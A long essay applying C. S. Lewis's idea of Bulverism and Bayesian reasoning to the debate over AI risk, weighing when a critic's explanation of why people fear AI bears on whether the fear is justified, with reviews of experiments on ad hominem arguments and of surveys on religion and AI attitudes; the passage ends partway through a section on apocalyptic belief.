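### Lewis and the invention of Ezekiel Bulver

In "Bulverism", an essay that the website Lewisiana dates to 1941, C. S. Lewis attacked the practice of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining the error. He invented a founder for it, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." In the version that Worldview Bulletin quotes, the boy realises at once that this method means he will never need to refute anybody. The example works well because the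 father's claim is a theorem, which stays true whatever his reasons for bringing it up.

Lewis was thinking of the Freudians and Marxists of his time. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, he imagined a Freudian who hears someone call Elizabeth I a great queen and diagnoses a mother complex, and a Marxist who attributes people's liking for economic freedom to their class. Lewis asked them whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some. If they taint all thoughts, Freud's and Marx's are tainted too. If a tainted thought can still be true, the diagnosis doesn't settle whether Elizabeth was a great queen. The same question applies to anyone who says that people believe in AI risk because of their social circle, since that person has a social circle too. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) summarizes Lewis's complaint as being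 that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons but their opponents only with causes.

Lewis's alternative was to check the argument. If a man has done his accounts and says he has plenty of money in the bank, you have to work through the sum yourself to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his wishes won't tell you. If you find a mistake, his wishes may help to explain it. Lewis concluded that you must show that a man is wrong "before you start explaining why he is ..." (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023).

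Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't refute it, but the rule that you must show a belief is wrong before you explain it is too strict. A historian may study why people came to fear AI without deciding whether they should. The rule also assumes that you have seen the person's reasoning and can check it. If a man only tells you his bank balance and asks for a loan, it makes sense to find out whether he has lied to other lenders. Most people following the dispute over AI risk are in a similar position, because they haven't seen the full arguments or can't evaluate them.

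### Where the usual inference fails

The inference from a person's motives to the falsity of what they believe usually goes like this, although critics seldom spell it out:

1. Maria believes that AI is dangerous because of X.
2. X would make her believe it whether or not it were true.
3. So her belief is no guide to whether AI is dangerous.
4. So AI is not dangerous.

X might be a frightening childhood, a salary or a group of friends. Someone could use the same inference against an engineer who is calm about AI by replacing "dangerous" with "safe" and making X his shares in an AI company.

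The first three steps may be sound. They resemble what philosophers call a debunking argument, which concludes that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with whether it is true. But each premise needs evidence. Most beliefs have several causes, and Maria's friends may only have persuaded her to read about AI, while the arguments she read then convinced her. In that case step 1 is at best half true. Step 2 is harder to prove, because it concerns what Maria would have believed if the facts had been different. Critics often show only that X was present. But fear, for instance, may make a person quicker to notice real dangers as well as more likely to believe in ones that don't exist.

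Step 4 does not follow even if the earlier steps are true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no guide to a room's temperature, since it would show 20 in a heatwave or a frost. That is no reason to conclude that the room is not at 20 degrees, only to ignore the thermometer and look for another. Similarly, someone who learns that Maria would have feared AI regardless should go back to whatever they thought before they heard her opinion.

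This also explains why step 4 can seem to work. Suppose a man selling bunkers says that a comet will hit the Earth on Tuesday. We already have excellent grounds for doubting him, because comets hardly ever hit the Earth, and his interest in selling bunkers stops his word from outweighing those grounds. His motive can therefore seem to show that he is wrong, although it only weakens his testimony. Anyone who thinks AI risk is just as far-fetched can reason in the same way, but they need grounds for that view other than Maria's motives.

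Step 3 is also narrower than it looks, because it rules out only Maria's belief as evidence, not her argument. If she has written down her premises, a reader can check them without trusting her.

### When the person is a fair subject

A barrister who shows that an eyewitness had left her glasses at home, or that she owes the prosecutor a favour, is attacking the witness, and courts encourage this. The jury can learn what happened only through her, so they need to know whether she could see and whether she would lie. If the barrister succeeds, the jury should stop relying on her word, but they should not infer that the defendant was somewhere else.

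A conflict of interest matters for a similar reason. When an AI company reports that its model passed a safety test, outsiders usually have to trust the company about which tests it ran and which results it left out. Its financial interest gives them a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, but much less reason to doubt an argument the company has published in full. Some claims rest entirely on the speaker's word, such as Coxon's account of what his colleagues said in private.

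Speakers can also make themselves part of the argument. If Maria says that people should believe her because she has worked on AI for twenty years, a critic may ask what she did in those years. If she never appeals to her experience, the question is irrelevant. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a paper on how people judge fallacies, describes researchers who think abusive attacks seem reasonable because they look like legitimate doubts about the speaker's authority, even when the speaker never relied on it.

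The test is therefore whether the critic's conclusion is about the speaker's reliability or the claim itself. One can apply it by completing the critic's sentence after the word "so". "She is paid to say that, so we shouldn't just take her word for it" may well be fair, but "She is paid to say that, so AI is safe" never is. Much of what people say in public is ambiguous between the two. In "so we needn't take this seriously", for example, "this" could mean either her word or her argument. Attacks on someone's reliability can also fail. Maria's rudeness to waiters, for instance, is hardly a reason to distrust her on AI.

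### Valentine Smith on trauma

Valentine Smith's suggestion that early trauma influences people's fears of AI is a good case for this test, because he knew the people he was writing about, hedged his claims and then answered dozens of objections. Smith, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Valentine, says in his profile there that he co-founded CFAR, an organisation that taught workshops on reasoning, joined the rationalist community in 2011 and mostly left it in 2018.

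Smith's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) says that the community talks about AI in a desperate tone, as if people were "excited and transfixed by the horror", and proposes a mechanism. Suppose that many very clever people suffered some early pain, such as not being held, before they had words or even the idea of a mother. An infant can only get comfort by crying. Smith suggests that such people still cry, in a sense, by experiencing the world as horrifying and using their adult minds to convey the horror to others. When their friends agree that everything is terrible, it feels a little like being heard, but nobody gets any comfort, so the cry has to become louder. Smith borrows a friend's comparison of this pattern to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while it actually loops.

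Smith says he isn't sure that anything of the kind is happening and isn't attached to the details. He allows that people who are confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore the idea as a distraction that is hard to falsify. He also accepts the danger itself, saying "I think there's a real concern", and he had pre-ordered the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He didn't ask anyone to change course in 2025, but proposed that if the situation felt basically the same in 2028, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom.

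Several readers thought he had committed a fallacy anyway. One said that the talk of trauma was too much like Bulverism. Another called it a genetic fallacy to assume that a group is wrong because of its trauma and conclude that its reasons for expecting doom are bad. This commenter also asked how the reasons could be worse coming from LessWrong when people with no connection to it gave the same ones. A third wrote that building a superintelligence without a reliable way to shape its behaviour is dangerous, whether or not the famous researchers who say so were "held as a baby".

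Smith replied to the critic who raised Bulverism that he didn't mean to treat everyone who disagreed with him as automatically wrong, and that he wanted to agree in advance on signs that could show whether he was wrong. He told another critic there was a "nonzero, but close to zero" chance that AI risk is a non-issue and all of it is projection. His best guess was that the doom was exaggerated but not fabricated.

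By the test above, most of the post is not a fallacious ad hominem, because Smith's conclusion that the community may be a poor judge of how bad things are is about its reliability. But the word "exaggerated" also implies a claim about the size of the danger. To support that claim, one has to know roughly how big the danger is, and nothing about people's infancy could show that. Smith doesn't estimate it independently, so the charge of Bulverism is partly justified on this point. A psychologist could just as easily explain calm about AI by supposing that infants who cry and get no answer learn not to feel alarm.

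Smith's other main reply was that we may be in a world that is heading for disaster, or in one where we are subconsciously terrified and see disaster everywhere. He claimed that no argument for doom, however sound, can show which world we are in, because frightened people would find such arguments convincing in both. That is true of arguments that merely seem convincing to frightened people, but a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so it would show that we are heading for disaster. One commenter also noticed that the two worlds don't exclude each other, since we could be terrified, in danger, both or neither. Terror is therefore something to allow for while trying to find out about the danger. Smith agreed that this is how it looks from outside, but said that people inside the terror may have to deal with it before they can see anything clearly. He gave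 the example of someone having a panic attack in a burning building, who can't deal with the fire while panicking. That seems right, and it's a good reason to calm down, but the fire in his example is real whether or not the person panics.

### What a quiet 2028 could show

Smith chose 2028 because of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI advances extremely fast over the next few years. He thought that by January 2028 everyone could see how much of it had come true. Commenters told him most forecasts in the community were for later dates. One said that the people they knew with fairly short timelines mostly had 2032 to 2037 in mind, and that a decision in 2028 would make no sense under about 80% of registered predictions. Smith admitted he hadn't known this.

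If little has changed by 2028, that will also be very weak evidence that trauma distorted the forecasts. We'd expect a quiet year if it had, but also if the forecasters had made an honest mistake, perhaps by extending a trend that then slowed down. We'd expect one even if they had made no mistake, because someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance by 2028 thinks a quiet 2028 is nine times as likely. Smith also predicted that if he was right, the community would find reasons to carry on as before. But people who had said 2035 all along would also carry on, without any inconsistency.

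To tell whether trauma or honest error explains a set of forecasts, we need evidence that would look different in each case. Forecasters who make honest and independent mistakes should be too late about as often as they are too early, and they should move their dates later when progress is slower than they expected. A forecaster who co-wrote the scenario joined the thread to say that he had done this, moving his expected date about a year later. Smith agreed that distress might show up as dates that are always too early, but thought this was a slow and noisy way to detect it. The test is also ambiguous, because forecasters who share a faulty method will all err in the same direction, whether or not they have experienced trauma.

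Other commenters suggested tests that could be run before 2028. One proposed using a standard mood questionnaire or heart rate measurements to find out whether people feel worse once they become convinced of the risk, and whether those who take up something like meditation or exercise become less likely to believe in it. Another proposed looking at which topics get attention. In this commenter's view, guessing when AI will arrive is more exciting than useful, and the reverse is true of studying the inner workings of AI models, so a community driven by emotion would spend too much time on dates. The commenter thought that most people in AI safety probably do. Such evidence could show that people are reacting emotionally, but not that the emotion comes from infancy.

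Some of the thread's evidence doesn't fit the trauma hypothesis very well. One commenter reported a lifelong anxiety disorder and little worry about AI. Another claimed to be more traumatised than most people there and to expect AI much later than they did. Smith answered that most kinds of trauma don't lead to this fear, just as most don't lead to alcoholism, and that it takes a particular kind in particular circumstances. He may be right, but unless he can say beforehand which kind, an anxious person who doesn't worry about AI can't count as evidence against his hypothesis. He cared more about a broader claim, that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening. This is more plausible and needs no theory of infancy, though the predictions may still be true, as with an availability cascade.

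The 2028 test would be very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. As one commenter pointed out, a quiet few years would be evidence that superintelligence is further off, but hardly any evidence about what it will do when it comes. Smith's condition may not even be met, because fewer people would say that things feel basically as they did in 2025 after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. That change is a response to the break-in and has nothing to do with their childhoods.

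### How attacks on scientists change belief in their claims

Attacks on the person are persuasive, whether or not they are fair. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared them with criticism of the research itself in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*. They gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named researcher, on subjects that were invented or so obscure that nobody would have firm views. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student read six claims alone and six with an extra sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. Another twelve claims disguised the purpose of the study.

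The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist. Barnes and colleagues then measured how far each attack moved the ratings from the average for the same claim without an attack. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. The table gives the average loss of support in points, with Cohen's *d* (the loss divided by the spread of the scores) in brackets. By convention, a *d* of about 0.5 is a medium effect.

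| What the extra sentence said | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist made up data in this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial interest, such as consulting for the manufacturer | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
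| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Colleagues think the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Barnes and colleagues predicted that fraud in the study itself would do the most damage, followed by a flaw in the study, and that purely personal attacks would do the least. They were wrong, because the first four attacks did not differ reliably from one another in either group. The two attacks on the scientist's competence had no reliable effect. Among the adults, pointing out a consulting job reduced support for a claim slightly more than pointing out the lack of a control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

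This doesn't show that the participants were reasoning badly. They knew nothing about foot powder and cancer except what Dr Martinez told them, and they had no argument to check, so his honesty was relevant, and a person who trusts him less should rely less on his claim. The experiment is therefore much more like hearing on the news that an expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% than like reading the expert's reasons. Barnes and colleagues say explicitly that they studied what influences people, not what should.

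Two of the results are still hard to defend. Without a control group, a study of foot powder is almost no evidence about cancer, whereas a paid consultant may have run a good study, so the missing control group should have lowered people's opinion of the claim more than the conflict of interest did. Some participants may not have understood why a control group matters, though the researchers think most did. A reputation for sloppy work hardly mattered, which is also odd, since a careless scientist can mislead people as badly as a greedy one. If people treat AI specialists the same way, a critic will gain more by saying that an opponent profits from a belief than by showing that the opponent doesn't understand the subject. Critics can use this tactic just as easily against true claims. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites accuse medical researchers of conflicts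 of interest.

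## How far the origin of a belief can change its probability

Barnes and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a claim when they learn that the scientist behind it had something to gain. Probability theory can show how much confidence they ought to lose, and can identify a few unusual cases in which the cause of a belief counts against it.

### One expert and one explanation

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance in favour for every nine against. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

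new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is real, and then learns that Maria, an expert, is worried. He hasn't heard her argument. He thinks she would be worried with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.2 if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds go from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%. (All these numbers are invented.)

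A critic now explains that Maria worries because her friends do. Suppose he is right, and anyone with those friends would worry with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability returns to 10%. The listener has lost a piece of evidence for the risk but has gained none against it, so he has no reason to go below 10%.

Usually a critic can show only that such a cause may be at work. If there is a 50% chance that it is, Maria's probability of worrying is halfway between its values with and without that cause, which is 0.85 if the risk is real and 0.55 if it isn't. The ratio is then about 1.55, and the listener ends up at about 15%. Even a 10% chance that her friends fully explain her worry would lower the ratio from 4 to 3 and the listener's probability from 31% to 25%. A critic can therefore weaken testimony a lot without proving much,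 but even a complete explanation of Maria's worry shouldn't take the listener below the initial 10%.

The listener's 10% may also depend on testimony. If he arrived at it by reading other experts who have the same friends, the critic's explanation applies to them too, and he has to work out what probability he would have given without any of them. That could be well under 10%, but he would only be discarding evidence he had wrongly counted.

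A listener can also count the same doubt twice. According to *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people trust a source less after it makes a claim they didn't expect. This is reasonable up to a point. If the listener starts out 50% sure that Maria is under her friends' influence, hearing that she is worried should raise that to 78%, because people under that influence worry more often than people who aren't. But the 15% figure already accounts for this. If he puts the 78% back into the calculation as though he had learned something new about her, he gets 12%, and by repeating the step he can get as close to 10% as he likes. He would be treating his lower trust in Maria, which came from his doubts about AI risk, as new evidence for those doubts.

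### When a bias makes testimony stronger

Few causes determine a belief as completely as the friends in this example do. A nervous expert is more likely to worry whatever the facts are, and an expert who owns shares in AI companies and would rather not think about danger is less likely to, but both may still respond to evidence. The table compares these cases, again with invented figures, for a listener who starts at 10%.

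| Expert | Chance of worrying if the risk is real | Chance of worrying if it isn't | Listener's probability if the expert is worried | Listener's probability if the expert is calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% | 3% |
| Nervous | 0.95 | 0.60 | 15% | 1% |
| Shareholder | 0.40 | 0.05 | 47% | 7% |
| Would worry regardless | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |

The nervous expert's warning is weaker evidence than the even-handed expert's, but her reassurance is stronger evidence, because she is hard to reassure. The listener should give little weight to the shareholder's calm but pay close attention if he starts to worry. A critic who dismisses warnings from anxious people should therefore give extra weight to an anxious expert who sees no danger, but critics rarely look for such experts.

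It isn't always obvious which row someone belongs in. If people resist believing what threatens their salaries, as Upton Sinclair said, a worried employee of an AI company resembles the shareholder in the table, and his warning is unusually good evidence. If alarm attracts investment, as Bender and Hanna say, the same employee is closer to the bottom row. Coxon's decision to leave before his shares vested is some reason to think he doesn't belong there.

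Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, would put nearly everyone in the bottom row. He argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so nobody has justified the assumption that their judgements count as evidence. If he is right, there is no point in explaining away Hinton's worry or LeCun's calm, because neither is evidence. But sharing a novice's biases doesn't bring an expert's ratio down to 1. Both may be overconfident, for instance, while the expert is still much more likely to notice a real danger.

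### Causes that do count against a claim

Someone's worry counts against AI risk only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that the person is more likely to worry when the danger is not real. Suppose a company hides real dangers to avoid regulation and publicizes imaginary ones to make its product sound powerful. If its chief executive would issue a warning with probability 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it wasn't, the ratio would be one half, and the warning should lower a listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 5%.

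Proponents of the hype explanation would have to establish something like this to make it an argument against AI risk. Showing that alarm is profitable isn't enough, because a company that profits from alarm will warn of danger whether or not the risk is real.

Politics has clearer examples. In the summer of 2015, Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, asked 252 American voters to rate the trustworthiness and expertise of five presidential candidates. The voters then read dialogues about an unnamed policy. One speaker had no idea whether the policy was good, which Madsen treated as a starting point of 50%, and then learned that a candidate had supported or attacked it. When Donald Trump supported the policy, the voters put the chance that it was good at 31% on average, and when he attacked it, they put the chance at 64%. When Bernie Sanders supported it, they put the chance at 65%. About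 58% of the sample were Democrats and 14% were Republicans.

So these voters treated Trump's opinion as evidence for the opposite, rather than ignoring it. This was consistent with their other answers, in which they estimated that someone neither trustworthy nor expert would support a bad policy 71% of the time and a good one only 18% of the time, about a quarter as often. Calculations from the voters' own answers accounted for 82% of the variation in the average judgements, but much less of the variation between individuals.

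A listener who dislikes the politics of AI safety advocates, or of AI companies, may trust them less, but can't learn the truth by believing the opposite of what they say. That would work only if they were more likely to fear AI when it was safe than when it was dangerous, and having different aims is no reason to think they would be. Reversing a politician's advice makes sense if you think he wants things you don't, but the size of AI risk is a question of fact.

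### Ten believers and one source

The effect can be larger when there are many experts. Suppose ten are worried, and each would be worried with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.4 if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views separately, the ratios multiply to 1,024, and a listener who began 10% sure that the risk is real should become more than 99% sure. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the ratio for the whole group is still 2, and the listener should be only about 18% sure.

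A critic who can show that the ten had a single source therefore has a much better argument than one who speculates about their childhoods. He can lower a listener's probability from 99% to 18% without suggesting that any of the ten is frightened, dishonest or irrational. His evidence is also easier to get, since who taught whom and who worked with whom is often on record. Sociological explanations of worry are strongest when they show a shared source, and the same argument applies equally to ten engineers who all learned from one teacher that machines are only tools.

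The critic doesn't need to be sure that the ten are repeating one source. A 1% chance that they are lowers the ratio from 1,024 to 28, and the listener should then be at 76%. A 50% chance lowers it to about 2.3, and the listener should be at 20%. The ratio falls this far because unanimity is a sign of copying. Ten people judging separately would all be worried only about 11% of the time if the risk were real, and about once in 10,000 times if it weren't, whereas ten people repeating one source always agree. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence until someone has shown that they didn't get their opinion from one another.

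The same is true of popular opinion. In *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema used Bayes' rule to calculate how many laypeople it takes to counter one expert, and asked participants for their own estimates. For example, if an expert's denial has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and each layperson's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, fifteen laypeople are enough to cancel the expert if their opinions are independent, but a million aren't enough if they all repeat one another.

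People who share a source aren't always just repeating it. Ten mathematicians who check an eleventh's proof have all read the same pages, but each of them could have found a mistake, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than one person's word. Many people who worry about AI would say they checked Yudkowsky's arguments in the same way. This is a good reply if they would have rejected the arguments had they been bad, and if we would have heard from those who did. Suppose a thousand competent people read an argument, 990 are unconvinced, and ten go into AI safety. The agreement of those ten is then very weak evidence, however carefully each of them checked. To judge how strong it is, we would need to know what proportion of readers were convinced, and those who weren't don't usually say so publicly.

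Even a completely successful explanation of this kind reduces ten witnesses to one, and the one may have had excellent reasons.

### Why a good argument makes the arguer irrelevant

In all these examples, the listener knows what the experts think but hasn't heard their arguments. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains what changes once the listener has heard them. In one of its examples, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs, there is a 90% chance that the path outside is slippery. If we know only that it's night, the chance is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not we also know that it's night. The time matters only because it is a clue to whether the sprinkler is on, so it adds nothing once we know that. Probability theorists say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

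Yudkowsky thinks experts and arguments are related in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who know the arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that good arguments exist, and a reader who already has the arguments doesn't need the clue:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each say something surprising about rocks. A listener gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the boy's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

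If a reader has followed and judged every step of Maria's complete argument, an explanation of why she believes the conclusion shouldn't change how probable the reader thinks it is, because the reader wasn't relying on her opinion.

### What the reader can't check

Yudkowsky says that this works only for someone who knows enough to understand the argument, since otherwise it is just "impressive noises". He also thinks that nobody can do entirely without authority, because a better expert is more likely to know about any opposing evidence, and because some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty years' more experience, than to the same statement from himself, although he has corrected a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

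Readers of the essay pointed out further limits. One commented that people rarely give their full technical case and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Someone replying accepted this, but maintained that people usually defer to authority too much when they can evaluate at least part of an argument. Seventeen years later, another commenter answered that many people now defer too little. Popular cranks have audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. One flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who has checked most of the argument may still have missed that flaw.

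If a reader can't judge the argument at all, the screening works in reverse, and hearing the argument adds nothing once he knows that a competent expert has examined and accepted it. He is in the same position as the listener who knew only that Maria was worried, and he has good reason to take her friends into account.

Most readers are somewhere in between, because they can follow the logic of the case for AI risk but have to take some of its premises on trust. Suppose Maria says that there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will develop goals of its own and, if it does, a 40% chance that nobody will be able to correct it. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance that both happen. A reader can check the multiplication and may have his own reasons for accepting the 40%, but he is taking the 50% on Maria's word. If her friends would have led her to say 50% whatever the evidence, he should replace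 that number with the one he would have given without hearing hers, and keep the rest of her argument. If his number is 10%, the result drops from 20% to 4%.

One LessWrong commenter considers psychological critiques of AI risk, such as calling the singularity a "rapture of the nerds", very weak ad hominems, but allows that they may be relevant to parts of the case that depend on the judgement of the people presenting it. Above all, he would want to check whether those people had fully considered the arguments against their position and looked for more. Another participant in the discussion wanted to start from a low probability, arguing that beliefs that come from religious or similar intuitions are mostly wrong. This argument about the prior depends on the track record of such beliefs.

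The first commenter is right to ask about counterarguments, since a person can mislead using only sound arguments. If a man tosses a fair coin a hundred times and truthfully reports every head but no tails, anyone who doesn't know about the tails will think the coin is biased. Checking his reports won't reveal the problem, because each one is true. A motive therefore matters even to a reader who can follow the whole argument, since people who want a conclusion may not look very hard for reasons against it. The reader can correct for this by reading the best case on the other side. Learning that someone left out counterarguments doesn't show that the conclusion is false, just as learning about the unreported tails doesn't show that the coin is biased towards tails.

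Arguments can also be incomplete even when nobody has a motive to leave anything out. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that in the early or mid-2000s it would have been unreasonable to be very confident in a fast take-off, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Supporters of the idea hadn't yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. When such arguments were published, a number of people found the slower view much more plausible, though the post doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against a fast take-off. A reader in 2005 who had checked every published argument for a fast take-off would still have missed part of the case against it, and couldn't have found that part by learning who the authors' friends were.

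What an arguer leaves out can be evidence. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives a Bayesian account of why weak praise can do harm. If a teacher who knows a student well and wants to help her says only that she is punctual, we infer that he had nothing better to say. Similarly, if a well-informed campaigner has every motive to give the best argument for AI risk and offers a feeble one, that is some evidence that no better one exists. A company that wants to reassure the public but can produce only slogans gives us a similar reason to worry. In these cases the arguer's motive helps to lower the probability of AI risk from its starting point, or to raise it in the company's case, but only in combination with the weakness of the argument, which somebody has to judge on its merits.

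### Experiments on ad hominem arguments

Psychologists have tested whether people follow Bayes' rule when they respond to attacks on a speaker. In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, Oaksford and Hahn (2013) assume that an unreliable source is as likely to assert a claim as to deny it, whether or not the claim is true. This gives the source a ratio of 1, the same as Maria's when her friends explain everything. Oaksford and Hahn also assume that people treat a speaker as reliable until given a reason not to.

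One of their examples is a man who has no idea whether to invest in a company. Its owner recommends it, and he becomes 99.5% confident that he should. He then learns that the owner is a sociopath, who has only an even chance of being reliable, and his confidence should fall to 75%. In the other example, a patient is already 80% sure that she should give up smoking, and her doctor's advice raises this to 99.9%. She then learns that the doctor smokes. The researchers treat this as reducing reliability by the same amount, but her confidence should fall only to 92% because she had other grounds for her belief. If this is right, ad hominem arguments should have the most influence on people who know the least about a subject.

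A source's reliability also limits how much even strong evidence from it should change a listener's belief. Hahn, Harris and Corner showed in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that this follows from the way reliability and the strength of an argument combine. For example, if a speaker has a 60% chance of being reliable, nothing he reports should raise an undecided listener's confidence above 80%. The limit applies only to evidence the listener has to take on the speaker's word, because a listener who can check an argument doesn't need to rely on the speaker to assess it.

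To test their model, Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students in London sixteen short dialogues. In some, one speaker has heard a man claim that Ford cars drive better, and the other replies that the man doesn't know the first thing about cars. The students rated how convinced the first speaker should be, before and after the attack. Averaged over all the dialogues, belief in the disputed claims fell from 50% to 37%. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the averaged ratings.

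That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers didn't measure what the students thought the speaker believed before hearing the man's claim. They chose the starting points that made the model fit best, and assumed that an attack cut the man's reliability to 50%. In every condition, belief after the attack stayed above the estimated starting point. In one, it fell from 71% to 52%, above an estimated start of 38%. This is what should happen if attacks only remove the support that testimony had given, but since the starting points came from fitting the model, it isn't independent evidence that belief doesn't fall below them.

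Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, avoided this problem. They studied arguments that something must be bad because Hitler did it or approved of it. Such an argument has some force if bad policies were more likely than good ones to win his approval, which would give his approval a ratio below 1. In two experiments, they calculated how convincing each participant should find the argument from probabilities the participant had supplied. In a third, they gave participants the relevant frequencies. The participants' ratings matched the calculations well, even though the researchers had adjusted nothing to improve the fit. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, found broadly similar results in two experiments on arguments that use a speaker's expertise to support a claim.

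These matches show that people combine their assumptions fairly sensibly, but not that the assumptions are true. Someone can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still badly underestimate the evidence if they wrongly believe that everyone worried about AI is repeating one man's views.

A rival theory, pragma-dialectics, treats a fallacy as a breach of the rules of reasonable discussion. Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, who developed it, found that people rate personal attacks as less reasonable than legitimate criticism, especially in scientific discussions. But people may disapprove of an attack and still let it affect what they believe, so Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran a version of van Eemeren's experiment that measured how far belief changed. If people judged arguments by the rules of discussion, an attack that broke a rule should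 have had no effect on belief. Bhatia and Oaksford report that the rules can't explain their results, and that people are extremely sensitive to whether information about a speaker is relevant to the truth of the claim. They doubt that jurors can disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

Barnes and colleagues expected that adding an accusation of misconduct to criticism of the research itself would lower support for a claim further, but the two together lowered it no more than the criticism did alone. The Bayesian account may also explain this result. If the study is worthless, it gives the claim no support, so the scientist's dishonesty can't reduce that support further.

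## Upbringing and religious background

A critic who attributes someone's fear of AI to their upbringing assumes that people with a certain background are more likely to have this fear, and that a belief someone owes to their upbringing is unjustified. The explanation counts against the fear only if both assumptions are true.

The personal blog post *AI doomerism might actually be a form of end-of-history illusion* (2023) mentions online suggestions that "AI doomers" tend to come from "a certain corner of the religious spectrum". The blogger doubted this, suspecting that a few high-profile cases had created a superficial impression of a link, and thought people should discuss the danger using only logic and evidence. The post then attributes the worry to a cognitive bias, with no more evidence than there was for the religious explanation.

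### How religious people feel about AI

The most direct evidence comes from *God or the Machine?* (2026), which reports two surveys. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans said how religious they were and how anxious AI made them. In the second, 411 religious Americans answered more detailed questions about their religion and said how much of a threat they considered AI. In both countries, people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI.

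The researchers also looked for mediators, the intermediate steps by which religion might produce these attitudes. They considered how progressive a person's moral views are, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and an aversion to "playing God". They suggest that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may explain part of the link.

If so, much of this unease differs from the worry in dispute. Someone who thinks that only God should create minds will object even to an AI that obeys every instruction, just as many people object to human cloning without expecting the clones to be dangerous. The same people are often wary of other technologies. Torres cites a 2016 Pew poll in which the most religious Americans were the most likely to say that gene editing for babies, brain chips and synthetic blood would be meddling with nature.

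Other studies don't show that religious people are especially uneasy about AI. Fel and Kozak (2025), two sociologists at a Catholic university in Poland, found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative. Non-believers had the most varied and most intense feelings. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) argues that resistance and openness to AI can coexist among religious people, citing the popularity of religious chatbots.

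Zheng focuses on chatbots because they are the form of AI that most of the public knows. This is sensible in a study of public attitudes, but an attitude toward chatbots can be very different from a view about AI risk. A churchgoer may dislike the idea of asking a chatbot for moral advice and never have considered whether a superintelligence could escape control. Soares, who wants a halt to AI development, could use a chatbot every day without contradicting himself.

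### Religion and the end of the world

Research on apocalyptic belief is more relevant to the dispute. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans in a preregistered survey. The sample included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

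Nearly a third of the sample expected the world to end within their lifetime, though not all of them expected extinction. Matthew Billet explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean extinction, while others mean that civilisation will collapse or be transformed, sometimes into a utopia.

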